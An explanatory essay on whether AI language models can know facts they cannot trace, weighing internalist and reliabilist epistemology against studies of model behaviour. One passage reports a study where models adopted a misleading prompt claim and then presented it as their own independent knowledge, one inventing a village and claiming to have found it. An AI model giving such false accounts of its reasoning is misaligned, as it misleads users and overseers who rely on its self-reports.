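# Can an AI model know a fact if it cannot explain the basis for it?

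## What it is to know a fact and to have a basis for it

A large language model is a computer program that developers train on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. If someone asks one for the capital of France, it will answer "Paris". It will also answer correctly tomorrow, in French, or if the question is reversed. But it can't give a useful reply when asked which text taught it this, because the fact must appear on a vast number of pages in the training data and the model has no list of them.

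People often talk as if an AI model knows that Paris is the capital of France. Budding (2025) points out in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that researchers who locate and edit "knowledge" inside models rarely define what they are attributing.

Most people, much like the model, cannot say where they learned many of the facts they know. Hardly anyone can name the lesson, book or relative from which they first learned that Paris is the capital of France, yet nobody concludes that they don't know it. In 1972 the psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic memory, which stores dated events from a person's own life, from semantic memory, which stores general knowledge. *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*, by Renoult and Rugg, explains that on Tulving's original account, semantic memory holds no record of how its contents got there.

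Some people have hardly any episodic memory. *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* (Elward and Vargha-Khadem, 2018) describes patients with damage, usually from around birth, to the hippocampus, a brain structure that memory for events depends on. A group of 18 patients had an average IQ of 95 and scored very well on tests of vocabulary and word meaning, but their average memory quotient was 61, against 108 for matched controls. These patients follow the news and build up a normal stock of facts about the world. They cannot remember the occasions on which they learned those facts, but it would be very odd to conclude that they know nothing.

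The comparison with amnesia shows that someone can forget where they learned a fact and still know it. It doesn't show that models know things, because a person with amnesia has seen and touched the world and a text-trained model has not. Someone who has forgotten the lesson about Paris can also usually still give some reason for believing that it is the capital of France (every map shows it, the president lives there). It is much less clear whether a person who couldn't give any reason either would still know it.

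### Truth, belief and justification

Philosophers call knowing that something is the case *propositional knowledge*. Knowing the city of Paris from having lived there is something else, and so is knowing how to ride a bicycle. The usual starting point is a three-part analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) sets out like this. A subject S knows a proposition P if and only if:

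1. P is true;
2. S believes that P;
3. S is justified in believing that P.

The truth condition is the easy one. Nobody can know that 84 is a prime number, because it isn't.

The belief condition requires S to have settled whether P is true, which is more than thinking P fairly likely. Whether a language model has beliefs in this sense is disputed, and the condition is contested even for people. The philosopher Colin Radford imagined Albert, who takes a quiz on English history convinced that he doesn't know the answers. Albert gives 1603 as the year Queen Elizabeth died, thinking he is guessing, and he gets this and many other questions right. Radford thought that Albert knows the date without believing it, since his many correct answers show that he once learned the history and still remembers it. Other philosophers reply that Albert has a tacit belief, or that he is too unsure to know.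 Many ordinary speakers side with Radford, and seem willing to say that people know something if they answer correctly, even if they think they are guessing.

The justification requirement excludes lucky guesses from knowledge. If William decides for no reason that a coin will land tails, and it does, his belief was true but he didn't know it. The word "justification" is misleading because it suggests that the person must have actively justified the belief, when most epistemologists require only that the belief have proper support. Most people have never tried to justify their belief that five plus five equals ten and wouldn't know how to if asked, but they still know it.

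Philosophers disagree mainly about what counts as proper support. According to the version of *internalism* most relevant here, whatever justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer on reflection. *Externalism* allows a belief to be justified by facts the believer has no access to, such as the track record of the process that produced it.

There may also be a weaker sense of "know" that does not require the third condition. A teacher who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria perhaps just wants the number who will answer "Vienna". In that sense, a language model obviously knows about Paris. Most philosophers who accept the weaker sense think there is also a more demanding one, and the argument about models concerns the more demanding sense.

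Meeting all three conditions is still not enough for knowledge. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) gives a counterexample. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Smith gets the job instead, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without realising it. His belief is true and he has good grounds for it. But he doesn't know it, because the belief is true only because of the coins in his own pocket, which his evidence was not about.

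Smith could accurately explain his basis by citing the president's assurance and describing the count. So the ability to explain the basis of a true belief does not guarantee knowledge. Gettier's case leaves open whether knowledge requires that ability.

Philosophers have spent sixty years proposing a fourth condition, or a replacement for the third, but no analysis has won wide acceptance. Since there is no agreed definition by which to judge a language model, anyone who answers the question about Paris has to choose a standard and defend it.

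### How a language model arrives at "Paris"

Software first splits a question into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In current designs, as Budding describes them, each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier in the text, so that "capital" and "France" can affect what the model computes at the end of the sentence. The second part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms the result further, and there is some evidence that it adds relevant associations. A *hidden state* is the list of numbers the model has computed for a token at a given layer.

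The model uses the final hidden state to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", a decent model gives "Paris" most of the probability. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure for the next token, hundreds of times for a long answer.

Each layer's computation depends on the model's *weights*, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Before training they are more or less random. During training the model predicts the next token in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. This process repeats an enormous number of times. Developers usually then train the model on conversations so that it answers questions instead of continuing them. After training, they hold the weights fixed. Researchers call the information stored in the weights *parametric knowledge*,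 to distinguish it from text that a user supplies in the prompt, but their use of the term does not establish that the model knows anything.

In this kind of training, the adjustments from one web page merge with those from all the others, and the weights don't record which page caused which change. An older sort of AI system, such as the expert system Cyc, works from a database of statements that its programmers entered, so someone could in principle find the line stating that Paris is the capital of France. A neural network has no such line, and a single weight doesn't generally correspond to a single fact.

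The algorithm also rewards the model for predicting whichever token came next, whether or not the text is true. If nearly all the training text had named Lyon as the capital of France, the model would answer "Lyon" just as fluently. Its correct answer depends on people having mostly written the truth about Paris, and on training having picked that up.

### Evidence, training data and computation

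"The basis for the answer" can mean at least three things, and people arguing about whether models can explain their answers often switch between these meanings.

The basis for a fact can mean the *evidence* for it. For the claim that Paris is the capital, this could be the location of the French government or the agreement of atlases. Philosophers add that the belief must also rest on the evidence. Suppose Ingrid has excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous but ignores it, and comes to think the place is dangerous because a black cat crossed the road. Her belief doesn't rest on her evidence. The missing link between them is the basing relation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* (2002) defines as holding between a belief and a reason for which someone holds it.

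Philosophers disagree about what makes a reason the basis for a belief, and *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) sorts their accounts into several kinds. On one account, the reason has to cause the belief. On others, it has to seem to the believer to be a good reason, or the believer has to be disposed to reconsider the belief on losing the reason. On a further account, the basis depends on what the believer would say to defend the belief if asked. A language model can easily satisfy this last account because it can produce a fluent defence of almost anything. On the causal account, the reasons in that defence are the basis for the model's answer only if they helped to produce it.

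"Basis" can also mean the *training data*, the texts from which the model learned the fact. These may contain evidence, as when an encyclopedia article explains how the French state works, or they may be travel advertisements and pub quizzes that mention Paris in passing.

"Basis" can also mean the *computation* that happened inside the model between the question and the answer. One computation might retrieve an association between France and Paris from the weights, and another might copy "Paris" from a document in the prompt, but the reader sees the same word either way.

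*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) sets out five philosophical definitions of knowledge in forms that could apply to models. It lists several things that might serve as a model's justification, including tracing an answer to training documents, a step-by-step derivation, cited sources and a well-calibrated probability. If a model is well calibrated, the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence are right about 90 percent of the time. These justifications are not interchangeable, because a citation offers a reader evidence without establishing where the model learned the fact. Calibration describes the model's track record and gives no reason for any one answer.

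### Ways of failing to explain

The mildest failure is to give no account of the basis. The model answers "Paris" and, when someone asks which text it learned this from, gives the honest but unhelpful reply that it learned from a broad range of material and can't name one.

A false account of the basis is worse than no account. Jon, one of the patients with developmental amnesia, once arrived at the laboratory after climbing 171 steps out of an underground station because the lift was broken. He confidently told the researchers that he had taken the lift. When they asked how he knew, he replied, "I always take the lift!" Elward and Vargha-Khadem interpret such cases as patients using general knowledge to fill in for an event they cannot recall.

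Language models do something similar. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined 2,763 responses in which models had followed a misleading claim in the prompt, and measured how often the model's written reasoning presented the claim as something it knew independently. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did so in 15.2 percent of its cases before a correction and about 9 percent after it. The uncorrected figure for OpenAI's GPT-4o was 6.2 percent. In one response to a prompt that linked The Hague to Douglas County, Llama made up a village of that name in Nebraska and reported having found it.

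Jon was wrong about the lift and Llama was wrong about The Hague, so neither case counts as knowledge on any view. A true answer with an invented history is harder to judge. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France, correctly answers "Paris", and adds that it learned this from a 1998 atlas that never existed. The invention is a good reason to distrust what the model reports about itself, but it is less clearly a reason to deny that the model knows the capital of France.

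An outsider can often explain the basis for a fact when the knower can't, though sometimes nobody can. When researchers showed Jon old newsreels of events such as the Hindenburg disaster and tested what he retained, they knew exactly which film was the source of anything he remembered about the events. With a language model, someone who has the training data can try to estimate which documents caused an answer, and someone who has the weights can study the computation. The search for documents may have no clear result, even in principle, for a fact as common as Paris being the capital of France, because removing any single page would probably not change the answer.

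The Paris case shows how a model can give one kind of basis for an answer but not another. When asked for evidence, it will give good reasons, though these may have played no part in producing the answer. It cannot name the training text. It can sometimes report one coarse fact about the computation, which is whether the answer came from a document in front of it or from its own knowledge. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving four models a one-sentence document and a question, then asking which of the two sources the answer had come from. If the document is "The capital of France is Paris", a model answers "Paris" and reports the document as its source. If the document is "Snow melted slowly on the hills", the model still answers "Paris" but reports its own knowledge as the source.

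Across 155 facts of this simple kind, the answer and the report were both as expected in 92 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the model and the type of document. One small model did worse with irrelevant documents, at 81 to 82 percent, mostly because it refused to answer. These scores slightly overstate how well the models report their basis, because when the document does name Paris, a model might draw on its weights anyway, and the report might reflect only that a supporting document was available. Afendulev and colleagues leave that possibility open, and they don't establish that such reports are reliable in general. Still, it is too blunt to say that a model cannot explain the basis for its answer, since it may be unable to say anything about the training text behind a fact but still give a probably correct report about the prompt.

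How much any of these failures matters depends on what knowledge requires, and there are four main positions on that:

1. A knower must be able to give its reasons, so a model that has no access to whatever supports "Paris" does not know that Paris is the capital.
2. Reliable success is enough, so the model knows if the process that produced "Paris" usually produces truths, whatever the model can report about itself (philosophers call this reliabilism).
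3. Knowledge is a causal structure inside the system, so the model knows if one internal state lies behind all the behaviour that depends on the fact, from naming the capital to giving directions to the French parliament.
4. The people who wrote the training text are the ones who know, and the model passes on their knowledge much as a printed atlas does.

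## The view that a knower must be able to give its reasons

If someone says that the President is in New York but can't explain how they know, most listeners will conclude that they don't know it. Internalism formalizes this reaction by requiring believers to have access to whatever justifies their beliefs.

Externalists agree that there must be some reason why the belief is likely to be true. But they do not require the believer to have "any cognitive grasp at all" of that reason, as the American philosopher Laurence BonJour puts it in a passage that Hauptli (2013) quotes in *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge*. BonJour thought it was a mistake to drop this requirement, and in 1980 he invented an example about a clairvoyant to show why.

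### Norman the clairvoyant

Norman has a completely reliable power of clairvoyance about certain subjects. He has no evidence for or against the possibility of such a power, or for or against his having it. One day he comes to believe that the President is in New York City, though he has no evidence for or against this. The belief is true, and it came from his clairvoyance under conditions in which the power is completely reliable.

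BonJour's argument goes roughly like this:

1. If coming from a reliable process is enough to justify a belief, then Norman's belief is justified.
2. Norman has no reason to think that his belief is likely to be true. From where he stands, it would be an accident if it were.
3. It is irrational to accept a belief that one has no reason to think likely to be true.
4. A belief that someone holds irrationally is not justified.
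5. So Norman's belief is not justified, and coming from a reliable process is not enough.

If knowledge requires justification, it follows that Norman doesn't know where the President is.

Premise 1 just states what the reliabilist is committed to, and premise 2 is true because BonJour wrote the story that way, so the argument depends mainly on premise 3. BonJour defends it by considering whether Norman believes that he is clairvoyant. If he does, he believes it for no reason, and one unfounded belief can't support another. If he doesn't, then as far as he knows he had no way of finding out where the President is, and he ought to treat the thought as a hunch and drop it.

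BonJour also imagines that Norman has fairly good ordinary evidence, though not enough for knowledge, that the Attorney General is in Chicago. Norman must bet a very large sum on where either the President or the Attorney General is. It seems more reasonable for him to bet on the Attorney General, even though his clairvoyant belief about the President is in fact safer.

Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, answers that none of this seriously challenges externalism, because BonJour's idea of what makes a believer rational and responsible is very doubtful. A reliabilist could grant that Norman is a careless thinker and still hold that his belief is justified. The bet has the same weakness, because a reliabilist can say that what Norman should do, given what he has to go on, is a different question from whether he knows.

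Other reliabilists accept that Norman doesn't know and try to explain why in reliabilist terms. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) finds several of these attempts unsuccessful and proposes a kind of "higher-order defeat", which comes, roughly, from grounds for doubting the source of a belief rather than for thinking the belief false. If this explains why Norman doesn't know, then a knower must be free of such doubts, which is a much weaker requirement than having reasons for everything it believes.

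Like Norman, a language model that answers "Paris" does not see the process that produced its answer. But Norman has no information about his power, while a model's training text includes a great deal about language models and how well they answer factual questions. A model could therefore argue that systems of its kind usually get capital cities right. BonJour's objection would not apply to the model if its confidence in "Paris" really depended on that argument, but the comparison with Norman holds if the model would have answered just as confidently whatever it had read about its own track record.

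### Mr. Truetemp and the people who read about him

In 1990 the philosopher Keith Lehrer gave an example that is closer to the case of a machine. A surgeon implants a device in Mr. Truetemp's head that combines an accurate thermometer with a computer that can generate thoughts. He doesn't notice its sensor on his scalp. The device makes him think of the correct temperature. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so often, but he accepts the thoughts without reflection and never checks a thermometer.

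Lehrer concludes that Truetemp has correct information but doesn't know the temperature, because he has no idea that the information is correct. Somebody built the device to be accurate, so a reliabilist can't dismiss the case as a freak of nature, as one might with Norman.

The argument persuades only readers who share the verdict, and philosophers have tested whether people do. In 2008 Swain, Alexander and Weinberg gave students a version in which a falling rock has rewired the brain of a man called Charles, so that his temperature estimates are always right. The students rated the claim that Charles knows it is 71 degrees from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average rating was 2.8 among students who read the story first, 2.4 among those who had just read about a chemist who plainly knows that mixing two floor cleaners makes a poisonous gas, and 3.2 among those who had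 just read about a man predicting a coin toss from a "special feeling". Swain and colleagues concluded that intuitions this unstable are poor evidence against reliabilism.

The order effect has not held up well. Ziółkowski's *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019) reports three attempts to repeat it, one in Polish and two in English, all of which failed. Three larger experiments followed. The clear case of knowledge was again the chemist in the first two, and in the third it was a woman who sees an apple on her kitchen counter:

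| Version of the story | Readers | Read first | After a clear case of knowledge | After the coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling rock, rated 1 to 5 | 1,626 | 3.61 | 3.47 | 3.53 |
| Falling rock, yes or no | 740 | 39% "knows" | 41% | 57% |
| Lehrer's device, yes or no | 555 | 61% "knows" | 65% | 68% |

Only the middle experiment found sizeable effects. Readers were more willing to say that Charles knows after reading the coin-toss story, and also after a story not shown in the table, in which a woman sees the only real barn in an area full of film-set fakes (52 percent). The differences in the last row were not statistically significant.

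So the intuition is probably more stable than Swain and colleagues thought, but it often isn't the one Lehrer wanted. Most people who read a nearly word-for-word copy of his story said the man knows the temperature. Most of those who read the rock version first and had to answer yes or no said he doesn't, but the average rating for the same story on the five-point scale was above the midpoint. An internalist can reply that the readers were not philosophers, or that some of them were using the weak sense of "know" in which a pupil who answers "Vienna" knows the capital of Austria. That may be right, but then internalists need to argue for the stronger sense rather than appeal to what everyone finds obvious.

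### Having a reason and being able to state it

Norman and Truetemp have no reasons at all for their beliefs. Even if both examples work, they show only that a knower must *have* reasons, not that a knower must be able to *give* them. A woman who has lost her speech after a stroke can look out of the window and know that it is raining. She has an excellent reason for her belief, because she can see the rain, even though she cannot say so.

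The word "accessible" is also ambiguous, since a reason can be accessible at every moment or only in principle. Suppose a man says that the bakery is shut, can't say how he knows, and remembers a minute later that he saw a sign on the door. If knowledge required access at every moment, he would have lost the knowledge for that minute and then regained it. It is more plausible to require only access in principle, meaning that he could find the reason by reflecting on what he already has. Reasons that a believer could find only by new tests must not count, since Norman could in principle test his clairvoyance and discover how good it is.

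For a language model, access in fact would cover whatever it can produce straight away, and access in principle would cover whatever further questions or longer written reasoning could draw out of the same weights. A model easily passes either test if the basis is evidence that Paris is the capital, but fails both if the basis is the particular text it learned from. Researchers who study its computation may find out what produced the answer, but that gives the researchers access, not the model. If the model then read their findings, it would be learning something new about itself rather than reflecting, like a patient reading her own brain scan.

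Models also have the opposite of the stroke patient's problem. They can defend almost any claim, so an eloquent defense is weak evidence that they have met the internalist's requirement. How accurate their explanations are is a separate, experimental question.

BonJour later put less weight on the word "knowledge". In a passage on The Information Philosopher's *Laurence BonJour* page, he allows that externalists may offer conceptions of knowledge and of justification, but insists that "having a reason is an essentially internalist notion". Someone could likewise grant that a model knows that Paris is the capital of France and still ask whether it has any reason to think so.

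### Knowledge as a position one can defend

Another tradition treats giving reasons as central to knowledge. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Wilfrid Sellars describes a man, Jones, who says "This is green" when he looks at green things. On an account that treats Jones as a kind of thermometer, he knows this because his reports reliably go with green objects. Sellars agrees that the reports need authority, meaning that a listener can infer from them that something green is there. But he thinks Jones must also recognise this authority, by knowing that his saying "This is green" is a reliable sign of green things in normal conditions.

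The requirement that Jones know his reports are reliable seems impossible to satisfy. He could learn this only from past cases in which he said "green" and the thing was green, but to know about those cases he would already have needed to know that his reports were reliable. Sellars replies that Jones must *now* remember that the earlier things were green, but need not have known it at the time. A child can acquire the habit of saying "green" in the right places long before anything it says expresses knowledge. For Sellars, to call a state knowledge is to place it among reasons, and so to connect it with "justifying and being able to justify what one says", rather than to describe what is going on in someone.

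Brandom (1995), in *Knowledge and the Social Articulation of the Space of Reasons*, develops the idea by comparing a person with a parrot that squawks "that's red" whenever it sees something red. The two may be equally reliable, but according to Brandom the parrot doesn't grasp what would be evidence for the claim or what follows from it. Because it doesn't understand the claim, it doesn't believe it, and it can't know what it doesn't believe. BonJour's objection to externalism is that a reliable process can't justify Norman's belief by itself, whereas Brandom argues that a merely reliable responder has no beliefs to justify.

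Brandom's other example is a toddler of twenty months who walks into the living room and says "The house is on fire." If his seven-year-old sister made the same sounds, she could be making a claim. She understands that if the house is on fire, the family is in danger and should leave, and that smoke pouring out of the kitchen would be evidence of a fire. In Brandom's terms, she *commits* herself to something, and we can then ask whether she is *entitled* to that commitment.

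He concedes that someone who can work with reasons in general may know a particular fact without being able to give any reason for it. Knowing still requires that general ability. On this version of the view, a language model's failure to explain the basis for one answer would not by itself show that it doesn't know.

A present-day model handles the inferences around "Paris is the capital of France" much better than a seven-year-old. It can say that Lyon is therefore not the capital, that foreign ambassadors to France will mostly live in Paris, and what would count as evidence that the capital had moved. If understanding consists in this practical skill, models seem to have it. Commitment is the harder part of Brandom's account, because he thinks commitments and entitlements exist only where people treat one another as having them. People do challenge chatbots and expect them to back down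 when wrong, but it is unclear whether they are holding the chatbot responsible or only operating it. A speaker who is good at this practice should also stand firm when a challenge is bad, but the models that absorbed a misleading claim about The Hague and then presented it as their own knowledge failed to do so.

Sellars sets a harder test, at least if we extend what he wrote about observation to facts learned from text. The model would have to judge correctly how reliable it is about capital cities and be able to use that judgment to defend its answer.

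### Reflective justification in models

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, applies internalism directly to models, using the philosopher Ernest Sosa's distinction between two kinds of knowledge. *Animal knowledge* is roughly true belief produced by a reliable process, while *reflective knowledge* also requires awareness that the process is reliable. Hila grants that neural networks have something structurally like animal knowledge, since they build internal representations of their data and generalise from them. But on Hila's account, models lack reflective knowledge because they reliably pass on information that people have already justified, without access to the reasons why it is well founded.

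Hila's main example comes from mathematics. A person can accept that there are transfinite numbers (infinite numbers of different sizes) because mathematicians say so, or work through the proof. Only the person who understands the proof can justify the claim. Everyone has to defer to others on most subjects, and Hila thinks this is acceptable as long as people apply the reflective standard in their own field and keep checking how reliable their sources are in other fields.

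Hila argues that models could not do the same, for two reasons. Models have no access to "ground truth", because people control the samples that models learn from and models can't evaluate evidence. They also have no reflective access to their own representations, and to know why they know something, they would have to represent to themselves the conditions under which they learned it.

The requirement about learning is too strong. Hardly anybody can represent the conditions under which they learned Pythagoras' theorem, and a person who can prove the theorem doesn't need to. The requirement treats the history of a belief as if it were the evidence for it. A model that writes out a correct proof has given the kind of reason that Hila's example calls for, though it is still unclear whether the model believes the theorem because of the proof. Hila also holds that a new hypothesis from a model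 needs a human explanation before it counts as knowledge. That is much harder to defend for mathematics now that models find new proofs and software can check every step.

The claim that models can't evaluate evidence is easier to test than the claim about reflection. A believer who holds a view for reasons should become more confident on meeting good evidence and less confident on meeting evidence against it. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, turned this into an experiment using Bayesian epistemology, which treats belief as a matter of degree and measures it as a probability. Write H for an answer, E for a new piece of evidence and θ for whatever the model has to go on already. Then:

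- E supports H if P(H | E, θ) > P(H | θ), so confidence should rise;
- E counts against H if P(H | E, θ) < P(H | θ), so confidence should fall;
- E is irrelevant to H if the two are equal, so confidence should stay where it is.

Kim and colleagues took questions from sets of science questions, trivia and school mathematics problems, each of which came with a passage supporting the right answer. They altered the passages in several ways and asked two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, to answer and to state how confident they were. GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions were as follows:

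| Text supplied with the question | Stated confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73% |
| Supporting passage | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Passage altered to conflict with the right answer | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Supporting passage plus some conflicting sentences | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Passage belonging to another question | 86.1% | 70% |
| Right answer reached by a guess or vague memory | 90.2% | 88% |

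Supporting passages raised confidence, as they should. Conflicting passages lowered it significantly only for GPT-4o, and only in its stated confidence, not in other measures such as the probability it gave to its words. Irrelevant passages lowered GPT-4o's confidence by six points and GPT-3.5's by fourteen, though they should have made no difference. The effect was smaller when the passage came from a completely different field. In another test, evidence attributed to an authoritative source produced higher stated confidence than evidence from an anonymous post, but the answers were sometimes less accurate.

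Kim and colleagues conclude that the models do not have justified beliefs in the Bayesian sense, though they allow that other theories of knowledge might give a different result. Their evidence does not fully support this conclusion, because the inequalities concern confidence in one fixed answer, while the experiment averaged the model's confidence in whichever answer it gave. On the mathematics problems, misleading working raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 74 to 93 percent while its accuracy fell from about 8 percent to 2 percent. If the model followed the false working to a new answer and was sure of it, it was responding to the evidence it had, and its fault was trusting that evidence too much rather than ignoring reasons.

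The experiment also had no human comparison group, and people are far from perfect Bayesians. Both models date from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to current models. Even a perfect score would show only that a model adjusts to evidence in the prompt. It would not show that the model's earlier answer rested on any evidence, which is part of the internalist's question.

### Infants and animals

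The oldest objection to internalism is that it is too demanding. A dog knows where its bowl is and a baby knows that its mother has come in, but neither can give reasons. If internalism implies that they don't know these things, perhaps its implications for language models should carry little weight too.

Brandom accepts that animals, strictly speaking, have neither beliefs nor knowledge, because they do not take part in giving and asking for reasons. They have similar states, which he writes as beliefs\* and knowledge\*, and he holds that only an externalist account of these can be given. This reply preserves much of what people say about dogs, provided their words are taken to refer to the starred states. But it sounds like a relabelling, and anyone who began by thinking that a dog knows where its bowl is will probably still think so.

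Hila's use of Sosa is more generous, since it counts animal knowledge as knowledge and reflective knowledge as a better kind. But this concedes most of the critic's point. If the dog knows about the bowl, then reasons are not necessary for knowledge, and a model with reliable answers knows in the same sense that Paris is the capital.

Internalists who require only that a knower have reasons, not that it be able to give them, can count infants and animals as knowers while still excluding Norman. On this view, the baby's experience of seeing and hearing its mother is itself a reason for its belief, whether or not the baby could ever mention it. Norman has no comparable experience of the President. A text-trained model has never seen Paris, so it doesn't obviously qualify either, unless some of its internal states can play the role that experience plays for the baby.

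This reply works less well for competent adults who seem to know things without having a reason available, such as people who have forgotten their evidence or chicken sexers who can't say how they tell male chicks from female. Brandom can treat these cases as local exceptions because the people involved are good at giving reasons elsewhere. BonJour's view doesn't allow such exceptions, and reliabilists take these cases as support for their view.

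## The view that reliable success is enough

Reliabilists ask only whether a belief came about in a way that usually leads to the truth, not whether the believer can access the basis for it.

### Armstrong's thermometer

The philosopher David Armstrong developed this idea in *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973) by comparing a believer with a thermometer. A broken thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is right whenever the room happens to be at 20 degrees. A good thermometer may give the same reading in the same room, but a law of nature connects its reading with the temperature, so in normal conditions it would not read 20 unless the room was at 20 degrees.

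Armstrong compared knowledge that doesn't rest on inference to the reading of a reliable thermometer. Someone's true belief that P is knowledge if, given certain facts about the believer and the situation, a law of nature ensures that anyone in the same position who believed P would be right. The believer doesn't have to be aware of this connection, which is why Lehrer's Mr. Truetemp is a problem for the theory. Armstrong still required true belief and used the comparison to explain what else knowledge requires, so he didn't think that thermometers know the temperature.

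For a language model, the connection would have to run from the French state to the people who write about it, and from their writing to the model's weights. Most people learned about Paris by a similarly long route. A bigger difference between people and models is that a model's weights stop changing after training. Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed it back in 2022. A model whose training text ended in 2020 will keep answering "Nur-Sultan" unless someone supplies newer text.

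A model differs from the stuck thermometer, which would have stuck at 20 whatever the temperature was. The model answers "Paris" because Paris was the capital when people wrote the training text, so its answer is still a good guide to the truth as long as the fact rarely changes. On Armstrong's view, a model could know the capital of France and the boiling point of water but not who is currently prime minister of France, even if it names the right person.

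### Reliable processes

Alvin Goldman, an American philosopher, gave the view its best-known form in a 1979 paper called "What Is Justified Belief?" Good reasoning, careful perception and memory seem to justify beliefs, while wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation don't. Goldman proposed that the members of the first group have in common that they mostly produce true beliefs. His theory, called process reliabilism, goes roughly like this:

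1. A belief is justified if it results from a process that doesn't take other beliefs as input, such as seeing, and that process usually produces true beliefs.
2. A belief is also justified if it results from a process that does take beliefs as input, such as reasoning or memory, so long as those beliefs are justified and the process usually gives true results when it starts from true beliefs.
3. Neither rule applies if the believer had another reliable process available that would have led them to give up the belief.

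The second rule is there because memory can't be more accurate than what goes into it. A woman with a perfect memory who learned all her history from a liar will remember the false things he told her.

A model's recall has the same limit, so a reliabilist has to look at how the fact got into the weights. Training can be treated as a process that takes in text and produces a tendency to give certain answers, though it isn't obviously a form of seeing or reasoning. It should be reliable about capital cities and much less reliable about home remedies, since its reliability depends on the people who wrote the text as well as on the algorithm.

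Suppose developers train two models with the same program, one on ordinary text and the other on text by writers who were lying about everything. Process reliabilism has the odd implication that only the first model's answers are justified, though neither model could detect the difference. Philosophers raise a similar objection about people, known as the new evil demon problem. If a demon gave someone a lifetime of convincing but false experiences, her beliefs would be false, but she would seem just as reasonable as anyone else. This suggests that justification does not depend on which world she happens to inhabit. The objection matters less for knowledge, because the deceived woman and the deceived model are wrong and so lack knowledge even if they are justified.

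The third rule could exclude many of the correct answers models give. A model with a search tool could look the answer up. Without one, it could answer several wordings of the question and compare the results. If its answers would have conflicted, and a sensible believer would have dropped the belief on noticing this, then a correct first answer wasn't justified on Goldman's theory.

### Success that comes from skill

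Reliability alone doesn't explain why Gettier's Smith lacks knowledge, since he trusted good testimony and counted the coins correctly but was right by luck. Ernest Sosa, whose distinction between animal and reflective knowledge Hila applied to models, responds to this problem in *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007) by comparing a belief to an archer's shot. A shot is *accurate* if it hits the target, *adroit* if it shows skill, and *apt* if it hits the target because of that skill. Suppose a skilled archer shoots well, a gust of wind blows the arrow off course, and a second gust blows it back. Like Smith's belief, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because its success is due to luck.

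Sosa defines animal knowledge as apt belief, meaning belief that is correct because of the believer's competence. Reflective knowledge also requires an apt belief that the first belief is apt. An adult who has never wondered how good her eyesight is can still have animal knowledge.

In *Knowing Full Well* (2011), Sosa adds the skill of judging which attempts are within one's abilities, which is useful for thinking about models. A hunter has to decide which shots to take as well as how to shoot. If she fires at everything that moves, she may make a brilliant shot at a distance where she nearly always misses. That shot is apt but badly chosen, and the best kind of success comes partly from choosing shots with good judgment.

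On this account, a model that answers "Paris" because training has made it competent at naming capital cities would have animal knowledge, if it has beliefs at all. It would need something more to know that it is good at capitals and bad at, say, the birthdays of minor politicians.

### The examinee and the forgotten newspaper

The most favorable case for reliabilists is Radford's Albert, who gives the right year for Queen Elizabeth's death but thinks he is guessing. If he had got nearly everything else wrong, the correct date would look like luck, but his run of correct answers shows that his memory of English history works.

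Armstrong and Goldman both require belief for knowledge, so they have to side with the philosophers who credit Albert with a tacit belief. Their theories commit them to a similar claim about a model that produces correct answers along with firm denials that it is sure.

Goldman's own case, from his 1999 paper "Internalism Exposed", is closer to a model's situation. Last year Sally read about the health benefits of broccoli in the science section of the *New York Times* and came to believe in them. She still does, but she has forgotten where she read about them and hasn't come across anything else on the subject. Goldman thinks that her belief is still justified and that, if it is true, she knows it. She can no longer recall any evidence for it, so the justification has to come from how she acquired the belief.

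An internalist could reply that Sally does have evidence, because in her experience what she remembers is usually true. Goldman answers by supposing that Sally instead read about broccoli in the *National Enquirer*, a supermarket tabloid, and trusted it completely. She would have the same general confidence in her memory, and broccoli would seem just as healthy to her. But her belief doesn't seem justified, and the only difference is where she got it.

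Sally has forgotten her source, but she once had the evidence. She understood the article, took the newspaper to be trustworthy and formed a belief for that reason. A model that can't name its source may also have been trained on the evidence, but it's doubtful that it ever did anything like this.

While a model is being trained to predict the next word of an encyclopedia article, its hidden states carry a lot of information about what the article states, so in a weak sense the evidence was once there. But the training algorithm would treat an advertisement or a forged letter in the same way. Unlike Sally, who distinguished between newspapers (at least in the better version of the story), it has no step that checks whether a passage is a good reason to believe what it says.

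The model might learn to distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones anyway. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found some sign of this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023). They trained models further on made-up definitions, using one tag for definitions that helped answer other questions and another for misleading ones. When the models were then trained on new definitions with the same tags, they absorbed more from those with the tag that had marked useful ones. So training can become sensitive to the quality of a source, though an experiment with artificial tags does not show how much this happens with ordinary web pages. Favouring a source because it has been useful for prediction may also fall short of treating it as evidence.

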